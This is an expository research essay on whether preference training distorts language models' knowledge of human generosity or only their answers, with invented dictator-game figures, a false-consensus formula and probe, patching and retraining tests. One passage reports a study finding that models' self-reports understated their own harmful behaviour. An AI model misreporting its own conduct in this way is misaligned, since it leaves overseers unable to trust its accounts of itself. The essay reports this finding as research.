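In most text outside the chat format, tuned models seem to behave much like base models. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without marking them as a user's message, it treated the words as part of a computer file and continued with the file's technical details instead of writing a poem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed another exception besides the coin flip. It always changed the subject when Marks and colleagues gave it the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax.

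Measurements of confidence also suggest that much of the change is concentrated in the assistant's own turns. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, the median was 0.02 on its own answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text. An entropy of 1.74 is equivalent to choosing among about six equally likely tokens, so the model was still uncertain about what came next in web text.

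However, preference training may weaken this separation. G. and Lindsey found that a tuned model is more confident when continuing its own writing than when continuing another model's. In Olmo 3 32B, this difference appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After DPO, it also appeared in the user's turn and in text with no chat format. The coin-flip bias in the Instruct version of Olmo 3.1 appeared at the same stage. Both results come from closely related models and may not hold for others.

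A trained model's continuations can each look like a base model's and still differ in how often each outcome appears. In the invented dictator game used earlier to compare the two views, half of the people gave nothing before training, and a change that spread fully would reduce this to 27%. Any single result in a laboratory report would look equally plausible in both cases, so telling them apart would require sampling dozens of continuations from each model or reading the probabilities directly at the point where the report states the gift. The coin-flip bias would have been just as hard to notice from one continuation, because "heads" is an ordinary way to finish the user's sentence.

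## What a forecast skewed towards kindness would prove

GPT-4's forecasts of giving in the dictator game were about 12 percentage points too high. To conclude that training on human approval changed the network's information about people, we would need separate evidence that the base model's forecasts were more accurate and that the network no longer contains the accurate figures.

### Five explanations for the same error

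Capraro and colleagues suggest, as one possible cause, that the skew may already have been in the pretraining text. People may write about generous acts more often than about the many times someone kept the money. If so, the base model should overestimate giving as much as the chat model does.

Even an accurate base model would not completely rule out the pretraining text as the source of the skew. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on both models' instruction data, and measured 32 cognitive biases in the four combinations. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with only the same tuning data. Yet some of the biases had barely been visible before tuning. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable,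 the base models scored 0.04 and −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the developers' own tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. Pretraining could similarly predispose a model to overestimate kindness, with the error appearing only after tuning. The study covers biases such as anchoring and framing, though, not forecasts of generosity.

The assistant may also give polite answers about people even though the network represents them accurately. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort, 2026) found a similar pattern in models' self-reports, which understated their own harmful behaviour compared with their answers to the same question about a generic AI agent. Or the model may use its own choice to predict other people's, as people do in the false consensus effect.

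Post-training also tends to narrow the range of a model's answers, which can distort an average. In the invented game used earlier, the starting model assigned probability 0.5 to giving nothing, 0.4 to giving half and 0.1 to giving everything. A simple way to imitate narrowing is to square these probabilities and rescale them, which gives 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 and lowers the average gift from 30% to 21%. Narrowing alone would therefore make people look more selfish in this game. It produces a kind forecast only if the most probable answer is already generous.

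Some direct evidence suggests that narrowing isn't the main cause. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models' answers to survey questions with people's. Raising the temperature, which spreads a model's answers out, changed GPT-4.1-mini's average bias by no more than 0.01. But a higher temperature barely raises the chance of answers to which the model gives almost no probability, so the test can't rule out severe narrowing.

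Finally, the stored information itself may have changed. The table sets out what each explanation predicts in its pure form.

| Explanation | Base model's forecast | Tuned model's figure in a neutral document | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Too high | Too high | Different tuning data leave the error in place |
| Polite answers | Accurate | Accurate | The error depends on whether the assistant is speaking |
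| Own choice as a guide | Accurate | Accurate, if no choice of its own is involved | The forecast moves when the model's own choice does |
| Narrowed answers | Accurate | Accurate, if only the assistant's answers narrowed | The error points towards the most probable gift |
| Changed information | Accurate | Too high | The error appears in every format |

### Using one's own choice as a guide

Psychologists usually test for false consensus with a design that Ross and colleagues published in 1977. Participants read about an everyday situation, such as a class voting on whether to write term papers alone or in teams. They choose an option and estimate how many other people would make the same choice. The group shows false consensus if people who chose an option give higher estimates of its popularity than people who rejected it.

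In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) gave four of these situations to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral. Each model answered as 40 fictional students. When the models chose freely, their answers hardly varied (GPT-4 chose to write the paper alone all 40 times), so there was no second group to compare. For the main test, the researchers therefore told each model which option it had chosen. Each model showed false consensus in three of the four situations, though the effect was generally weaker than in people.

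Telling a model what it chose makes the result harder to interpret, because the chosen option is then in the prompt and a model might raise its estimate for any option the prompt emphasizes. Choi and colleagues say they also found the effect where free choices did vary, which is closer to what a test of generosity needs.

A simple formula shows how to run such a test:

forecast = (1 − w) × estimate from other information + w × own choice

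Here *w* is the weight the model puts on its own choice. Suppose the model would give 50%, its other information correctly implies an average gift of 30%, and it forecasts 36%. Then *w* is 0.3. If an instruction makes the model keep everything, its forecast should fall to 21%. A control prompt should describe somebody else keeping everything, because reading about selfishness could also lower the forecast.

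The formula fits GPT-4's errors badly. A model that splits evenly would need a *w* of about 0.6 to move the average from 30.6% to 42.4%. If it blended its own choice with the real distribution of gifts using that *w*, it would predict that about 70% of people give exactly half, far more than GPT-4 predicted. This comparison assumes that GPT-4 would itself have split evenly, as GPT-4o did in later experiments.

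Researchers also need to observe the model's own choice instead of asking the model to describe it. When Blandfort asked models how they would behave, the correlation between their answers and their actual behavior was only 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behavior just as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

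### Four numbers instead of one

Finding out whether post-training caused a skew takes at least four measurements. A researcher would have the base and tuned models each play the dictator and record how much they give, then ask each model how much people give. In the invented figures below, people give 30% on average and the tuned model always splits evenly.

| Pattern | Base choice | Tuned choice | Base forecast | Tuned forecast | Shift in choice | Shift in forecast | Difference |
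|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices only | 30% | 50% | 30% | 30% | +20 | 0 | 20 |
| Both | 30% | 50% | 30% | 42% | +20 | +12 | 8 |
| Inherited from text | 42% | 50% | 42% | 42% | +8 | 0 | 8 |

The last column compares the two shifts, in percentage points:

difference = (tuned choice − base choice) − (tuned forecast − base forecast)

A study of the chat model alone could identify the first pattern but couldn't distinguish the other two, because the model chooses 50% and forecasts 42% in both. The shift in the forecast would distinguish them, since it is 12 points if post-training caused the skew and zero if the model inherited it. The difference between the shifts in choice and forecast would not, because it is 8 points in both cases.

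The difference is also noisy. If the four measurements are independent and each has a standard error of 2 points, the difference has a standard error of 4, so a result of 8 would be only just distinguishable from zero. With several model families, it makes sense to calculate the shifts within each family before averaging, as Liu and colleagues do for cooperation.

A clear case of the second pattern would show that post-training made the forecast kinder, but not that the network's information had changed. Polite answers would produce the same four measurements, and so would false consensus with a *w* of 0.6.

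### What a base model's choice means

The base model's choice is the least reliable of the four numbers. A base model has no default speaker to make the choice, so its choice is nearly the same as a forecast about an unnamed participant.

If the two base figures are equal, as they are in all three rows of the table, they cancel out of the formula, and the difference becomes the tuned choice minus the tuned forecast. Someone who reported only the difference would then learn nothing from testing the base model. It is safer to report each shift separately and to add a comparison in which both models act as the same described person.

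The format of the prompt can also hide a real change. Base models assigned about 90% probability to the decision tokens when Shapira and colleagues ended the prompt with an unfinished record, but less than 10% when the ending was looser. Suppose a badly chosen format makes half of a base model's forecasts random, with an average of 50%, while the other half stay at the correct 30%. The measured average is then 40%. If the tuned model forecasts 42%, it would seem to have inherited its forecast from the base model, although post-training had raised it 12 points from 30%.

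Prompting each model in both plain text and the chat format, as Shapira and colleagues did, would help to expose such problems in all four measurements. If the tuned model's forecast were too high only in the chat format, that would suggest that tuning had changed how the model answers rather than the information it has.

### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to test both a model's own choices and its predictions of people on the same moral task, in base and tuned models alike. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* reports choices and predictions for whistleblowing, but only for tuned models. Shapira and colleagues, and Binz and colleagues, compare how well base and tuned models predict people, but their scores don't show whether the errors lean towards kindness.

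Li and colleagues come closest. They used 406 survey questions with answers ordered from least to most benevolent, and their score keeps its sign:

bias = (model's average position − people's average position) / number of options

On questions about socially desirable behaviour, the average bias was 0.059, or about a quarter of one step towards the kinder end of a four-option scale.

Three chat models answered as themselves, as a described respondent, and by predicting what that respondent would choose. They were most benevolent when answering as themselves and least benevolent when predicting, but even their predictions were kinder than people's real answers. In a separate comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, tuning raised the average bias at four of the five model sizes and lowered it slightly at the other.

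Together these results look like the "both" pattern. However, the comparison of the three ways of answering covered only tuned models, so it can't show how much tuning moved the predictions specifically. The effect is also weak on questions about prosocial behaviour, which matter most for the dictator game. On these, the average bias across the 23 models in the results table was only about 0.01, and six models were less prosocial than people. Survey answers also make people look more generous than they are with money.

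Li and colleagues go further and conclude that tuned models have lost some of their ability to imitate unkind people. When they rewrote the personas to be antisocial and self-interested, the models' answers on prosocial behaviour, social desirability and harm aversion still didn't fall below the human average. But they tested these personas only on tuned models, so the base models might have failed too. Some chat models also keep nearly all the money when told to be selfish, which is evidence against a general loss of this ability.

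In another test, the researchers showed each model its answer and asked whether it "truly reflect[s] this person's background, or your own preference". The models then moved their answers closer to the human average but didn't reach it. This result fits both false consensus and politeness, although the question is itself a hint that the answer was too kind.

### Telling a changed answer from changed knowledge

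The simplest test is to have the base model and the tuned model fill in the average gift in a neutral document, such as the laboratory report described earlier. The experiments should be too recent for either model to have memorized the results, and the base model should do well on the same documents. Even if the tuned model is too optimistic both there and in conversation, tuning may not have changed its information about how much people give. The assistant's preferences may be affecting how the model fills in the document, as they may have done in the coin-flip experiment at Anthropic and in Nguyen's tests of open models.

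A researcher could also train a probe, a small model that estimates a quantity from another model's hidden states. The probe would learn to predict real average gifts from the base model's hidden states as the base model processes the instructions of many experiments. If the probe was still accurate on the tuned model, whose written forecasts were too high, the tuned model's hidden states would still contain the accurate information.

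Probes can mislead because they may pick up something that merely accompanies what they are meant to measure. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of suppressed features in a small network, recommends checking what a probe does when the target is absent. Here, a probe for the average gift shouldn't find one in a recipe. The paper also recommends separating the size of a signal from its ability to distinguish cases. A tuned model could overestimate every gift and still rank the experiments correctly by generosity.

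The meaning of a direction may also depend on which character is speaking. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that a direction found from the assistant's preferences between tasks controlled the choices of every other persona tested. In open-ended answers, it seemed to make an evil persona more evil. The direction apparently represented what the current character wanted rather than what a kind assistant wants. A probe for generosity therefore also needs to be tested on miserly characters.

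Patching could help locate the change. The researcher would replace the tuned model's hidden states at a middle layer with the base model's while the tuned model is forecasting. If the forecast stays at 42%, the later layers are probably adding the kindness as they turn the information into an answer. If it falls to 30%, the skew arises earlier and could be either altered information or an early signal that the assistant is speaking. Patching in the opposite direction may be less useful, since Du and colleagues found that a tuned model's states often don't work when patched into its base model.

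### Hidden or erased

Fine-tuning experiments show that a behaviour can disappear long before the information behind it does. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small networks on an invented language in which each symbol could be expanded by several rules, for example six. They then fine-tuned the networks on text that used only three of the six. The share of the other three rules in the networks' own output quickly fell from about half to nearly zero. But when those rules appeared in a text, the networks could still interpret them and predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

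A chat model could similarly stop making selfish choices but still understand them in other people. How long it keeps that understanding may depend on details of training such as the learning rate, η (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Suppressing the behaviour took time proportional to 1/η, while losing the representations took time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first time and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues found a similar delay in a network that had learned two languages and was then trained on only one. Neither experiment involved preference training, which penalizes some answers instead of just leaving them out of the training data.

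Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how information can become inaccessible without being erased. They trained networks on facts about invented people, then on facts about new people only. In one version, recall of some of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered although the network never saw them again, and later declined slowly. Early in training, the new facts had pushed all the old representations in the same direction:

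push on each old fact ≈ −α × average error signal from the new facts

The number α measures how much the internal representations of different facts have in common. A shared shift hides the old answers but leaves the differences between them mostly intact. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored the old facts.

If preference training had shifted all of a network's forecasts towards kindness in this way, removing one direction might make them accurate again. In the slow decline, however, undoing the shared shift helps less and less as changes to individual facts accumulate.

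### What a quick recovery would show

A last test is to retrain the chat model slightly and see how few examples it needs before its forecasts become accurate. If a few are enough, the network probably already contained most of the information. Centaur's improvement doesn't settle this, because its training started from a base model rather than a chat model.

Retraining is an imperfect test because it also teaches the model. A model whose forecasts are all 12 points too high could learn from a handful of results to subtract 12, even if it had kept no accurate figures. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) reduces this problem by retraining on paragraphs about a topic that leave out the answers to the test questions. Retraining on games without sharing would do the same for forecasts of generosity, but the test should cover more than the average. If the model can again predict, in experiments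 it has never seen, the separate groups who give nothing and who give half, it has done more than learn to subtract 12.

The speed of recovery also needs a baseline for comparison. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares models after unlearning, a procedure meant to remove particular information, with models retrained from scratch without that information. After seeing five of the forgotten examples again, models from two of the unlearning methods reached 90% accuracy on the forgotten material sooner than the retrained models. A model from another method also recovered quickly but scored 0% on material it was supposed to keep, so a model can recover quickly despite serious damage to its other knowledge.

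A chat model that has never read about selfish people would be hard to build, but training on false results could serve as the comparison. If the model's forecast started at 42%, one copy would train on real results averaging 30% and another on altered results averaging 54%. If both copies learned equally fast, the speed would show only that the network is easy to train towards new figures. If the copy trained on real results learned much faster, and its forecasts also improved for games outside its training examples, retained knowledge would be the more likely explanation. A slow recovery would be harder to interpret, because the information could be gone or the examples could be poor at recovering it.
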